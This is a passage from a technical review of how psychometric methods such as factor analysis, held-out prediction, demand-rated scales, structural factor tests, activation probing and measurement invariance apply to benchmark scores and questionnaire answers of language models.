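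Held-out prediction hardly helps to decide whether there is a general factor. The structure with unrelated factors predicts as well as the bifactor model, probably because an AI model's other answers on the same benchmark already predict its next one well. Hardy and colleagues interpret poor predictions as a sign of overfitting, but overfitting can't easily explain the 0.73 for correlated factors. The higher-order structure is a special case of the correlated-factors structure with only nine fewer parameters, and it reaches 0.94. With thousands of AI models in the data, nine extra parameters shouldn't worsen prediction this much, so the estimation may have gone wrong.

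Most of the benchmark factors in the bifactor model are also unreliable. *Recommendations for Adjudicating Among Alternative Structural Models of Psychopathology* (Waldman et al., 2023) compares the reliability of rival models' factors because fit indices are a poor basis for choosing between models. In the bifactor model, the general factor has a high reliability of 0.85. The factors for instruction following and difficult mathematics reach 0.68 and 0.62, but the other four are between 0.25 and 0.29. The data therefore support a general factor and perhaps two narrower ones, rather than all seven factors.

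None of the six structures removed the local dependence. Questions from different benchmarks were generally more strongly related than any of the structures predicted, which could reflect shared answer formats as well as shared skills. The main exception was IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems. The structures predicted too strong a relation between these two. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may impair the kind of reasoning MuSR requires.

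They acknowledge that bifactor models exaggerate general factors in human data and that nobody has studied whether the same happens with language models. When they compare structures, they treat related AI models as independent, so the clustering that Strauss and Preacher warn about could have biased the comparison toward the bifactor model. Their other two analyses account for relationships between AI models.

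One of these divides the variation in benchmark scores among its sources. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks account for 43 per cent. The model's contributor accounts for about 9 per cent, more than its architecture (4 per cent) or its type of tuning and deployment (2 per cent). Difficulty affects all models alike, so it doesn't change their ranking. When it is excluded, the contributor accounts for about 15 per cent of the remaining variation. "Contributor" here means the account that submitted a model, together with whether the model is still available, so it stands in for unrecorded differences in training data, computation and method. Any of these differences could raise many scores at once, and none of the six structures includes them.

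The last analysis estimates how performance rises with model size. The reliability of the slope is 0.53 for raw scores and 0.97 for the general factor. A reliability of 0.53 means that the slope's variation across benchmarks, contributors and other conditions is almost as large as its average value. Hardy and colleagues warn that the two numbers aren't directly interchangeable. About half of the instability in the raw slope involves differences between benchmarks, which a single general factor can't have. Without that part, the reliability for raw scores would be about 0.70.

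A plain average of the six benchmarks would also have only one slope, so the 0.97 is weak evidence that the general factor is a real ability. The slopes of the other factors are more informative. Most are close to zero, as expected if size acts through the general factor, but the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, also rises with size. This supports the earlier suggestion that size acts mostly through broad abilities and partly on particular tests.

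## Do latent factors predict scores on tests they were not built from?

Predicting held-out scores is a harder test of a factor model than fitting the scores used to estimate it. A researcher estimates factors from some scores and uses them to predict others that were left out of the estimation. The predictions are more accurate when the loadings reflect structure that recurs in other AI models rather than chance patterns in the sample.

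An accurate forecast doesn't show what causes the scores. In the four-benchmark example, a single ability, Thomson's overlapping elements and a network of direct links all imply the same six correlations. The best linear forecast of the reading score depends only on those correlations, so its accuracy isn't evidence for any one of the three explanations over the others. Some good predictors aren't plausible causes. In Zhu's data, release date and model size together predict 46 per cent of the variance in four benchmarks, but releasing a model later doesn't in itself make it more capable.

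### Leaving out one benchmark at a time

Zhu took a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Of its 548 model configurations, 421 had scores on enough of the twelve benchmarks to include, and 96 had scores on all twelve. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning that they imitate paid work. GDPval covers professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 covers command-line work, τ²-Bench covers tasks that require tools, and τ³-Banking covers multi-step banking procedures. Companies consult such rankings when they buy AI systems, so it matters whether these benchmarks measure anything that a general score misses.

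Zhu tested this by leaving out one benchmark at a time. For GDPval, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside the GDPval column, which leaves eleven benchmarks.
2. Divide the 96 configurations into five groups, called folds. Use four for training and one for testing.
3. On the training configurations alone, standardise the eleven benchmarks, fit the factor model and calculate the weights that turn benchmark scores into factor scores.
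4. Apply those weights to the test configurations.
5. Learn from the training configurations how GDPval depends on the factor scores, predict GDPval for the test configurations and record the squared errors.
6. Repeat with each fold as the test fold, then with each of the other benchmarks as the target.

Estimating the factors once from all the data would leak the answers into the predictions. Suppose that in the four-benchmark example a researcher computes a factor score from all four benchmarks and uses it to "predict" reading. This score correlates with reading at 0.64, while a factor score from the other three benchmarks correlates with it at only 0.56. The first correlation is too high because the reading score is part of its own predictor. A subtler leak occurs if the factor analysis leaves out the GDPval column but includes the test configurations. The weights then already reflect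 the peculiarities of those configurations, so the prediction error is too low.

Step 5 still uses the GDPval scores of about 77 training configurations to estimate how the benchmark relates to the factors, so the target benchmark isn't completely new to the procedure. The procedure also doesn't reserve the strongest models for testing, which Kearns did, so it shows little about how well factors predict the scores of the next generation of models.

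### Four hypotheses, two failures

Zhu fixed four hypotheses before the analysis, one of them in two parts:

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Supported |
| The first factor tracks release date | R² of at least 0.30 | 0.505 | Supported |
| Adjusting for date weakens it | Share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Not met |
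| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor after adjusting for date | Only one factor kept | Not supported |
| Several factors predict economic benchmarks better than one index | Interval excludes zero and most of the four improve | 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) | Supported, with linear methods |

According to file timestamps, Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the data, but made it public only afterwards. Timestamps are weaker evidence than advance registration, especially because the leaderboard was already public. However, Zhu lists the departures from the plan and acknowledges the failures.

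The first failure means little, because the bootstrap interval for the 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. The plan also called for one row per base model, and with those 89 rows the drop is 24.1 points, which would have passed. Zhu based the 15-point threshold on a misreading of Kearns's results that attributed a fall from 72 to 41 per cent to adjusting for size. Zhu acknowledges the mistake but did not change the threshold.

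The second failure is more informative. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But two other tests also loaded most heavily on that factor: Terminal-Bench Hard (0.82), which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, and AA-Omniscience (0.69), which tests broad knowledge and penalises made-up answers. The factor therefore isn't specific to economic work, even in the analysis that favours it most.

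### What the extra factors add

The predictive test compared several sets of predictors for the economic benchmarks. The errors below are in standard deviations of the target benchmark:

| Predictors | Typical error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and size | 0.741 | 46% |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
| First of three factors alone | 0.950 | 11% |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 81% |
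| Three factors plus facts about the model | 0.438 | 80% |

Using the three factors instead of the plain average reduced mean squared error by 0.037. The gain is small because the average already provides most of the predictive accuracy. Predictions clearly improved for three of the four benchmarks, but the interval for the improvement on τ²-Bench included zero. Some individual predictions were still far off. For example, one version of Grok 4.3 scored more than one standard deviation higher on GDPval than predicted.

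The twelve benchmarks probably contain more than one dimension, because Zhu's gain grew from 0.021 with two factors to 0.059 with five, and adding factors wouldn't help if there were only one true factor. Part of the gain might still come from better weights, since a plain average isn't the best that a single factor can do. In the four-benchmark example, where one factor produces everything, the best weights for predicting reading reduce the squared error by 0.011 compared with a plain average.

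Three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by an average of 0.048 with the same linear method, so the improvement isn't unique to the economic benchmarks. When Zhu left out one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors. The predictors for Terminal-Bench v2.1 also included Terminal-Bench Hard, which probably contains similar tasks. Testing whether economic benchmarks contain information that academic ones lack would require leaving out all four economic benchmarks at once, which Zhu didn't do.

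The gain also depends on the learning method. It appears with ridge regression and elastic net, two forms of linear regression that shrink the coefficients to limit overfitting. With random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, three factors did worse than the average on all four benchmarks, by 0.23 and 0.18 respectively. Zhu gives more weight to the linear result because the tree methods had larger errors even when the average was their only input, and because 96 configurations is a small sample for them. However, the plan had not specified which method to use.

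The way Zhu computed the factor scores may explain much of this reversal. The formula leaves out the correlations between the factors, so each score loses whatever its factor shares with the other two, which is mostly the general level of performance. This would explain why the first factor alone predicts only 11 per cent of the variance, although it supposedly dominates the data. A linear regression can recover the general level by adding up the three scores with suitable weights, but a decision tree divides the models by one score at a time and must approximate the sum in many small steps. Running the tree methods again with ordinary factor scores would show whether the reversal reflects the structure of the data or only the form of the inputs.

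### How the two verdicts can differ

Structural validity, in Zhu's sense, requires a group of benchmarks to form its own factor. Predictive validity requires several factors to predict scores on the benchmarks better than a single index does. A group can easily have predictive validity without structural validity.

Suppose twelve benchmarks all correlate at 0.75, except for four that correlate with one another at 0.85 because they share something extra. The second eigenvalue is only 0.45, far below the 1.57 threshold from parallel analysis with 96 models, so the structural test yields one factor. If a researcher predicts one of the four from the other eleven benchmarks, their plain average explains 77.7 per cent of the variance and their best weighted combination explains 81.4 per cent. The squared error falls by 0.037, the same as Zhu's figure.

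In this example, predictions for the other eight benchmarks improve by only 0.004, whereas in Zhu's data they improved at least as much as predictions for the four economic benchmarks. The extra structure in Zhu's data must therefore be spread across the whole battery. Ordinary parallel analysis sets a high threshold for a second factor, which may also explain some of the conflict between the conclusions.

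The conclusion about prediction depends on the interval for the gain excluding zero, and near-copies among the configurations can make that interval too narrow. Zhu calculated the interval with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws configurations at random from the sample, with replacement, and recomputes the gain. If the sample contained ten near-copies of every model, the bootstrap would treat them as independent, and the interval would be less than a third as wide as it should be. Having copies in both the training and test folds would also make the predictions look too accurate.

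With only one row for each of Zhu's 89 base models, the gain is 0.038 (interval 0.020 to 0.056), so near-copies of this kind hardly affect the result. Successive versions of a company's model still count as separate. Each configuration also contributes four errors, one per economic benchmark, and the pooled interval is about as wide as it would be if those errors were unrelated. If they were perfectly correlated, the interval would run from about 0.002 to 0.072, barely excluding zero. The choice between linear and tree methods is a much larger source of doubt, and the interval doesn't account for it.

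### Rating the questions first

A factor model can't forecast scores on a benchmark that no AI model has taken, because the benchmark's loadings have to be estimated from scores. An alternative is to judge in advance what each question requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues developed 18 scales for this purpose in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), and published a revised version under the same title in *Nature* (2026).

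Eleven scales cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which make questions harder without requiring more ability. A rubric with examples defines levels from 0 to "5 or above". For instance, a puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

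Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. To estimate a model's logical reasoning ability, they took the questions at each level of logical demand, excluded any that were rated higher on another demand, and calculated the share the model answered correctly. They fitted the S-shaped curve of item response theory to these shares, using the rated demand as the difficulty. The model's ability is the level of demand at which its predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

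Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability score of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge and answered 62 per cent of the 3,785 relevant questions correctly. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would push its accuracy below 40 per cent, but its ability score would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level of difficulty wouldn't change.

Item response theory normally estimates each question's difficulty from the answers of many AI models, so adding models can change the difficulties and, with them, every model's estimated ability. On the demand-rated scales, the difficulties come from the rubrics, and each model's ability is estimated from its own answers alone. The fifth model in the first worked example, which raised a correlation from 0.72 to 0.91, would not have changed the demand-rated abilities of the other four.

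Zhou and colleagues argue that factors are unstable because the population of models keeps changing, and they cite the shift from three factors in Burnell's study to one in Ilić and Gignac's. This example only partly supports their argument, because the two studies also used different tests and methods. In a supplement to the *Nature* article, Zhou and colleagues add that factor analysts have to interpret their factors afterwards, whereas a rubric defines the ability before anyone runs a test. This is an advantage of rubrics, since some factor names poorly describe the tests behind them.

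### Forecasts from rated demands

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings could predict if a model would answer a particular question correctly. For each of the 15 models, they trained a random forest on the 18 ratings plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two methods that use the text of the question, a fine-tuned language model and a random forest based on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words). The table gives the AUC (0.5 is no better than chance), averaged over the models with more weight on the more accurate ones:

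| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The last column is a stricter test than Zhu's, because the random forest saw no answers from the target benchmark. The ratings predict less accurately on new benchmarks but still do clearly better than the alternatives on average. The advantage nearly disappears for some of the strongest models, such as OpenAI's o1, for which the ratings reach 0.710 on new benchmarks and the fine-tuned language model reaches 0.704.

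These forecasts come from the ratings, not from the 18 estimated abilities, so they are only indirect evidence for the abilities. Zhou and colleagues also report that six of the ratings predict almost as well as the full set. As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the number of dimensions is an assumption of the method, which would return 18 abilities for any language model. Accurate forecasts therefore don't show that there are 18 separate abilities.

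### What the ratings assume

The scales depend less on the choice of AI models but heavily on the ratings. Five human raters agreed well with one another (averaging 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good), and GPT-4o agreed with their consensus at 0.86. The ratings could still be wrong, because people and GPT-4o could share a mistaken idea of what makes a question hard for a language model. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its answers were the easiest to predict. Its role as rater probably doesn't explain this, since its answers were also the easiest to predict for the two methods that didn't use its ratings.

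Another assumption is that the selected questions isolate one ability. A question that rates 4 for both logic and natural science counts towards the estimates of both abilities. Suppose a model can handle all level-4 logic, but half of the level-4 logic questions also require level-4 science, which it can handle only half the time. It will get 75 per cent of the level-4 logic questions right, and its estimated logical ability will fall because of gaps in its scientific knowledge.

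The abilities also depend on which questions represent each level. Only about 300 questions test the understanding of other minds, and very few good ones are at level 5 or above. The best of the 15 models still answered many level-5 questions correctly, so the fitted curve has to extend beyond the data to find the level at which they would succeed half the time. To constrain the curve, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight in the fit. An ability above 5 therefore depends partly on that choice, and newer models would probably score above 5 on many of the scales.

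If the ratings are right, they can explain seemingly contradictory results. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scores 90.5 per cent on GSM8K but 13.3 per cent on OlymMATH Hard, though both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. According to Zhou and colleagues, a typical GSM8K question requires level 2 quantitative reasoning, well below the model's ability of 4.5, while OlymMATH Hard has demands of around 4 and even 5 on some scales.

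Zhou and colleagues call this a causal explanation. They also use it to predict that the model's GSM8K score would hardly change if its quantitative reasoning ability fell from 4.5 to 3, but would drop sharply if that ability fell to 1. Few factor analyses make such specific predictions. But the evidence for the explanation comes from comparing questions of different difficulty, and they didn't lower the ability in any model to see whether its scores would fall.

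## Does changing a model change its scores as the factor implies?

Further training can change a model's scores in ways that the correlations between models don't predict. Suppose three AI models score 50, 60 and 70 per cent on a mathematics test, and the same on a writing test, so the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. Their developers then give each model the same extra mathematics training, which raises its mathematics score by 5 points and lowers its writing score by 3. The new scores are 55, 65 and 75 in mathematics and 47, 57 and 67 in writing, and they still correlate perfectly. A researcher would find one strong factor both before and after the training, even though every model improved in mathematics and got worse in writing.

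*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) compares intelligence with height to show why a cause of differences between people need not be a cause within one person. Platform shoes let a person reach the same shelves as someone naturally taller, so height has the same effect within people as between them. No one has shown that intelligence works like this, and a factor model can fit a population without fitting most of its members.

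Local homogeneity is the assumption that the same statistical model holds within individuals as between them. Suppose that, among AI models of equal ability, 70 per cent answer a certain question correctly. Each model might have a 70 per cent chance of getting it right, or 70 per cent of the models might always get it right and the rest never. Borsboom and colleagues consider this difference untestable in people, because a researcher would have to ask the same person the same question many times and erase the memory each time. A researcher can easily repeat a question to a language model, because it keeps no memory between separate runs. But repeated runs only show how a model's answers vary at its present ability, while a causal claim is about what happens when that ability changes.

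Peter Molenaar made a more general version of the argument in 2004, using ergodicity, a concept from thermodynamics. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) write in *Ergodicity in psychology* that results carry over from a population to an individual only if the process doesn't change over time and every individual has the same statistical properties, including the same average. In one of their examples, each person becomes less anxious after a drink, yet people who drink more are more anxious on average. A finished language model may meet the first condition better than a person does, but a model in training doesn't meet it. The second condition fails too, because different models have different averages.

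A model's position on a factor can also change without any change to the model. If stronger models join a leaderboard, every older model falls relative to the average. Borsboom argues that this counts as a legitimate intervention on a latent variable, since the variable only represents where an individual stands in a population. He admits that this reading fits poorly with most research, such as studies of whether antidepressants reduce depression. It fits just as poorly with a developer's claim to have improved a model's reasoning, because that claim is about a change in the model itself.

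### Effects in proportion to the loadings

*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) shows how to test the causal interpretation of a factor without observing the factor. It distinguishes a basic factor model, which only describes how the scores vary together, from a structural one. In a structural model, the scores have no effects of their own, and other variables can affect them only through the factor.

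Suppose an intervention, such as extra training, changes the factor by an average of Δf. If it acts only through the factor, the average change in test i is

Δxᵢ = λᵢ × Δf

because the leftovers don't respond to it. Dividing each test's change by its loading must therefore give the same number for every test. In the four-benchmark example, training that raises the factor by 0.5 should raise the scores by 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 standard deviations. The table compares this with training that mostly improves mathematics:

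| Benchmark | Loading | Gain if the factor rises by 0.5 | Gain from the other training | Rise in the factor that this second gain implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (mathematics) | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| B (coding) | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| C (science) | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| D (reading) | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The second kind of training can't have worked through the factor alone, because the factor can't have risen by both 0.50 and 0.06.

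Gains have to be in standard deviations across models to be compared with the factor loadings, but developers usually report percentage points. If mathematics has a loading of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 10 points, and reading has a loading of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 20 points, a rise of 0.5 standard deviations in the factor should add 4.5 points in mathematics and 6 in reading. Reading then gains more points despite its lower loading.

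Because of sampling error, a researcher who compares separate groups of trained and untrained models on only mathematics and coding would need about 32 models per group for the lopsided gains in the table to reach statistical significance. Testing the same models before and after training would require far fewer, because each model's peculiarities largely cancel out.

The rule also applies outside experiments. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt prove that if the structural model is true, differences in average scores must be proportional to the loadings for any outside variable, even if something else influences both the variable and the factor. The earlier prediction that model size's correlations with the benchmarks should follow the benchmarks' loadings is an instance of this rule.

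They offer two statistical tests of it. The first compares the effects with estimated loadings. It needs scores from at least three tests and assumes that the parts of those scores the factor doesn't explain are uncorrelated. The second checks whether the effects keep the same proportions from level to level of the outside variable. It doesn't use estimated loadings, but the variable must have at least three levels, such as no extra training, a little and a lot. If a little training raises the mathematics score by 0.45 and the other three scores by 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and a lot raises mathematics by 0.90, then a lot should raise the other three by 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60.

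VanderWeele and Vansteelandt present the conditions behind the two tests as equivalent, but the second condition is weaker. If a little training gives gains of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and more training doubles all four gains, their proportions stay constant and the factor model passes the second test. It would fail the first test because those proportions don't match the loadings.

Their example is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a questionnaire of five statements with a strong single factor. In a study of older Americans, people in the top third on the scale were 0.74 times as likely to die within four years as those in the bottom third. For four of the statements taken separately, the figure was between 0.72 and 0.85. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", it was 0.98, or practically no difference. The first test rejected the structural model,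 with a statistic of 57.25 for 12,135 people, where anything above 9.5 would have been significant. The second, which combined survival with earlier physical activity to get four levels, also rejected it decisively.

### What a failed test leaves open

A failed test shows that the factor isn't the only route between the outside variable and the scores, but the factor may still have an effect. The second kind of training in the table might have raised the factor by 0.07 and also raised the mathematics score directly by 0.39, perhaps through leaked questions or practice with the answer format. In that case, a real general ability could still exist. The training might instead have improved a separate mathematical ability, or there might be no common ability at all.

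The pattern of gains can help decide between these explanations. In the earlier mutualism example, where four abilities help one another grow and have equal loadings, an intervention on one ability would raise it three times as much as each of the others. If a single factor caused all four, raising that factor would raise them equally.

Proportionality can also fail for two technical reasons. If the science and reading benchmarks share questions, the estimated loadings will be wrong, and the first test may reject a factor even when the change affects scores only through that factor. And if most models already score 98 per cent on a benchmark, their scores can hardly rise, however much the ability improves.

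Thomson's sampling model can also pass this test, so a pass is weaker evidence for a single ability than it looks. In that example, the four benchmarks draw on 81, 64, 49 and 36 of 100 independent elements. If training strengthens every element by 0.05 standard deviations, the mathematics total rises by 81 × 0.05, or 4.05. That total has a standard deviation of √81, or 9, so the gain is 0.45 standard deviations. The gains on the other benchmarks are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, the same pattern as if a single ability had risen by 0.5. Training that strengthens only a few elements would break this pattern. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt therefore recommend trying many different treatments and outcomes, and they regard repeated passes as evidence for a structural factor but not as proof.

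An intervention that bypasses the factor can also change what later factor analyses find. Suppose half the models in the running example receive training that directly raises their mathematics and coding scores by one standard deviation each. The correlation between the two scores rises from 0.72 to 0.78, and the correlation between mathematics and science falls from 0.63 to 0.56. The tetrad products, which were all 0.30, become 0.33, 0.24 and 0.24, so a single factor no longer fits. If the training had acted only through the factor, one factor would still fit.

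This could easily happen on a real leaderboard as companies adopt a new training method. Some of the disagreement between factor analyses from different years may therefore come from changes in training practice rather than errors in the analyses.

### Gains from training

Some results from earlier sections bear on proportionality, although the researchers collected them for other purposes. Anything that acts only through a general factor must move all the scores in the same direction. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, instruction tuning correlated positively with reasoning scores and negatively with language modelling scores. Hardy and colleagues report that larger models can do better on one benchmark but worse on another. Neither result fits the claim that training or size affects scores only through a general factor. Both results come from comparisons between existing models, but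 the same rule applies to those.

Unequal gains in the same direction are harder to interpret. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the newer models' advantage was 2.7 times as large on GSM8K as on MMLU. A single ability could produce this difference if a given rise in it raised GSM8K scores 2.7 times as much as MMLU scores. The one correlation between two benchmarks can't determine both of their loadings, so we can't tell from these data whether the gains were proportional to the loadings.

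The fact that equal practice removed the advantage is better evidence that much of it was a direct effect on the scores.

### From questionnaire answers to activations

Researchers can also look for a latent trait inside a model. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) compared language models' outputs with their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They used 14 Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Seven were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and seven were their instruction-tuned versions.

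The human data came from 272 Taiwanese students who filled in seven questionnaires with 16 subscales, covering traits such as empathy, loneliness and extraversion. Hsu and colleagues gave a language model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to answer the other six as that student would. They repeated this for every student and every questionnaire, then compared the correlations between subscales in the model's answers with those in the students' answers.

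Larger models reproduced the human pattern better but exaggerated it. For the largest instruction-tuned model, the two sets of correlations agreed at 0.81, with a slope of 1.53, so two pairs of traits whose correlations differed by 0.20 among the students differed by about 0.31 in the model's answers. The smallest instruction-tuned model had a slope of 0.52, so it understated the differences.

The exaggeration might only reflect random error in the students' answers, which weakens human correlations. Hsu and colleagues corrected for this with alpha and still found slopes of 1.19 to 1.39 in models with at least 7 billion parameters. That result depends on using one alpha for each whole questionnaire, even where the questions cover separate traits, such as positive and negative mood. When they corrected all 16 subscales separately, the slopes fell to between 0.62 and 0.92. Several subscales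 have only two questions and alphas as low as 0.30, so this probably overcorrects. But the slopes were still only 0.80 to 1.05 with the nine subscales whose alpha was at least 0.70, and they rose above 1.2 again only with the five most reliable subscales. The larger models clearly exaggerate the observed correlations but may not exaggerate the underlying ones.

### What the activations show

Hsu and colleagues first looked for an arrangement of traits in the models' activations. For each subscale, they averaged the activations when the prompt described someone with the highest possible answers, and again when it described someone with the lowest. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction in activation space. If loneliness and life satisfaction correlate negatively in people, their directions should be roughly opposite.

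In the three largest instruction-tuned models, the similarities between directions matched the human correlations at 0.37, 0.42 and 0.66. In the base models, the match never exceeded 0.14. Yet the largest base model's answers exaggerated the human correlations, with a slope of 1.28, even though the similarities between its directions hardly matched them. Either the answers don't depend on how the directions are arranged, or the method misses how base models represent traits.

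Comparing each base model with its instruction-tuned version gives a similar result. Instruction tuning raised the slope of the answers by 0.22 on average. In models with 7 billion parameters or more, it was associated with a much better internal match (a gain of 0.46), but in smaller models the match hardly changed (0.02). The outputs of small models can therefore change while the measured arrangement barely changes.

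The second method was a probe, a simple regression that predicts a student's real answers from the model's activations just before it responds. For one Llama model, 78 of 96 subscale predictions were statistically significant, with a mean correlation of 0.29. The correlations between the predicted traits had slopes of 1.38 to 1.77 across nine models, even in small models whose own answers had slopes near 0.5. In their abstract for the machine learning conference ICML, Hsu and colleagues suggest that models encode structured representations of psychological constructs and that their outputs differ mainly in how the models read out those representations.

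The full paper is rightly more cautious. Hsu and colleagues ran the same regression on artificial data with known correlations and found that it inflated the slopes, to as much as 1.56 with noisy data. After they subtracted an estimate of this inflation, the remaining differences ranged from −0.09 to 0.66. The estimate is approximate because they took the noise level from the trait directions instead of the probe.

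The prompt also already contains the student's answers to one questionnaire, and the probe is trained on the students' real answers to another. If the activations merely preserve the prompt, the probe itself can learn how the two questionnaires are related in humans. This would explain why the probe slopes vary so little between models. Shuffling the activations among students lowered the slope from 1.70 to 0.25 in one model, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because shuffling also pairs students with other students' prompt answers. Running the same regression on the prompt answers alone would show how much the language model adds.

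A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a trait, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers, or that the information takes the form of a single quantity that affects many answers.

Steering comes closer to a causal test. Hsu and colleagues added each trait's direction to a model's activations and recorded how its answers on every subscale changed. In one run with a Llama model, the pattern of changes correlated with the human pattern at 0.28 (p = 0.009). In another run, which used the high-minus-low directions, the correlation was 0.14 (p = 0.216). The results also varied with layer and method.

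Before these comparisons, they subtracted each direction's average effect and each subscale's average response to isolate relations between particular traits. If steering acted only through one factor, the effects of any two directions would be proportional to each other across all the subscales. The comparisons don't test this, because the subtraction also removes most of what a general factor would produce. The original table of effects could be used to test it.

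Hsu and colleagues describe the steering as exploratory and say it doesn't show that these directions produce the answers in the main task. A researcher could test whether they do by removing a direction while the model predicts a student's answers and checking whether the predicted traits still correlate as before.

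## Do tests made for humans measure the same traits in AI models?

Most studies of personality in language models, including that of Hsu and colleagues, use questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. To interpret a model's answers as they would a person's, researchers have to assume measurement invariance, meaning that the test relates to its latent variable in the same way in both populations. Psychologists check this when they translate a test or compare age groups, and the same reasoning applies to comparing people with AI models.

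The factor model in earlier sections expressed each score as a deviation from the average, which hides differences in average level. To compare two populations, we need to add an intercept τ (tau):

x = τ + λf + e

The intercept is the expected answer from a respondent whose trait value is zero. Suppose people rate "I make friends easily" from 1 to 5, and the question has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8. Someone whose sociability is 1 should then answer 3.8 on average.

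Invariance has three main levels, each of which also requires the previous ones:

| Level | What must be the same in both populations | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions load on which factors | Whether the traits divide up in the same way |
| Metric | The loadings | How strongly a trait relates to other things, and how much respondents differ in it |
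| Scalar | The intercepts | Average levels of the trait |

If the loading were 0.4 for AI models, a one-point difference between two answers would correspond to 1.25 units of sociability in people but 2.5 units in models. If the loading were the same as in people but the intercept were 4, a model with a trait value of zero would give the same answer as a person at 1.25. A researcher who compared average answers would then report that models are more sociable than people, even if both groups were equally sociable on average.

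Tests of scalar invariance can miss this mistake. Suppose training makes models agree with every statement half a point more strongly. If every question has a loading of 0.8 and agreement always counts towards the trait, the shift looks exactly like a trait difference of 0.625, and the test detects no violation. As with alpha, reversed questions such as "I am quiet" would reveal the problem.

### Who is the population?

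Human factor analyses describe differences between people. The closest equivalent for AI is a table with one row per model. But many studies use only one model and ask it the same questions hundreds of times. Its answers vary because a language model chooses its words partly at random, with more randomness at a higher "temperature" setting. The correlations in these studies therefore describe variation between runs of one model.

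Suppose a model gives the highest answer to every question about sociability in all 400 runs. Its answers are completely consistent, but because they don't vary, a factor analysis of the runs can't find a sociability factor. In a factor analysis across many models, the same answers could help define a strong sociability factor. The absence of a factor in one model's repeated runs is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the trait.

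In other studies, researchers tell a model to answer as a different person each time. The correlations then describe the simulated people, so the question is whether those people resemble real ones. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares real and generated answers to a questionnaire with one part about PCs and another about mobile devices. The two sets of answers largely agreed on which questions needed review. But people chose the lowest of four answer categories in 21.5 per cent of their answers about PCs, while the model chose it in 0.18 per cent. The generated data suggested that the PC part needed only harder questions, but the human data showed that it also needed easier ones.

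Simulated people also seem to have simpler personalities than real ones. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study of four workplace questionnaires, the general factor's share of the common variance was 8 to 12 percentage points larger in the models' answers than in the employees' answers on every questionnaire. A matching factor pattern, even with above-chance congruence, therefore doesn't guarantee matching loadings or averages.

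### Early personality studies

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr and colleagues gave language models a 50-question test of the Big Five, the five broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. The models often agreed that they were introverted and also that they were extraverted. Exploratory and confirmatory factor analysis of the answers didn't reproduce the five factors found in people. The comparison therefore failed at the configural level, which must hold before the other levels can.

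Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, treated each of three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, as a population. They collected 401 sets of answers from each model, at randomly chosen temperatures, and compared them with the answers of 365 people in the UK. They used two questionnaires, one on six personality traits, including honesty-humility, and one on "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty.

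GPT-3.5 had a higher average score than people on sadistic cruelty, which might have suggested that it was unsafe. The correlation between honesty-humility and the dark trait of successful psychopathy was −0.57 in people, −0.24 in GPT-4 and +0.41 in GPT-3.5. Another researcher might have taken the GPT-4 result as evidence that the questionnaires work for that model.

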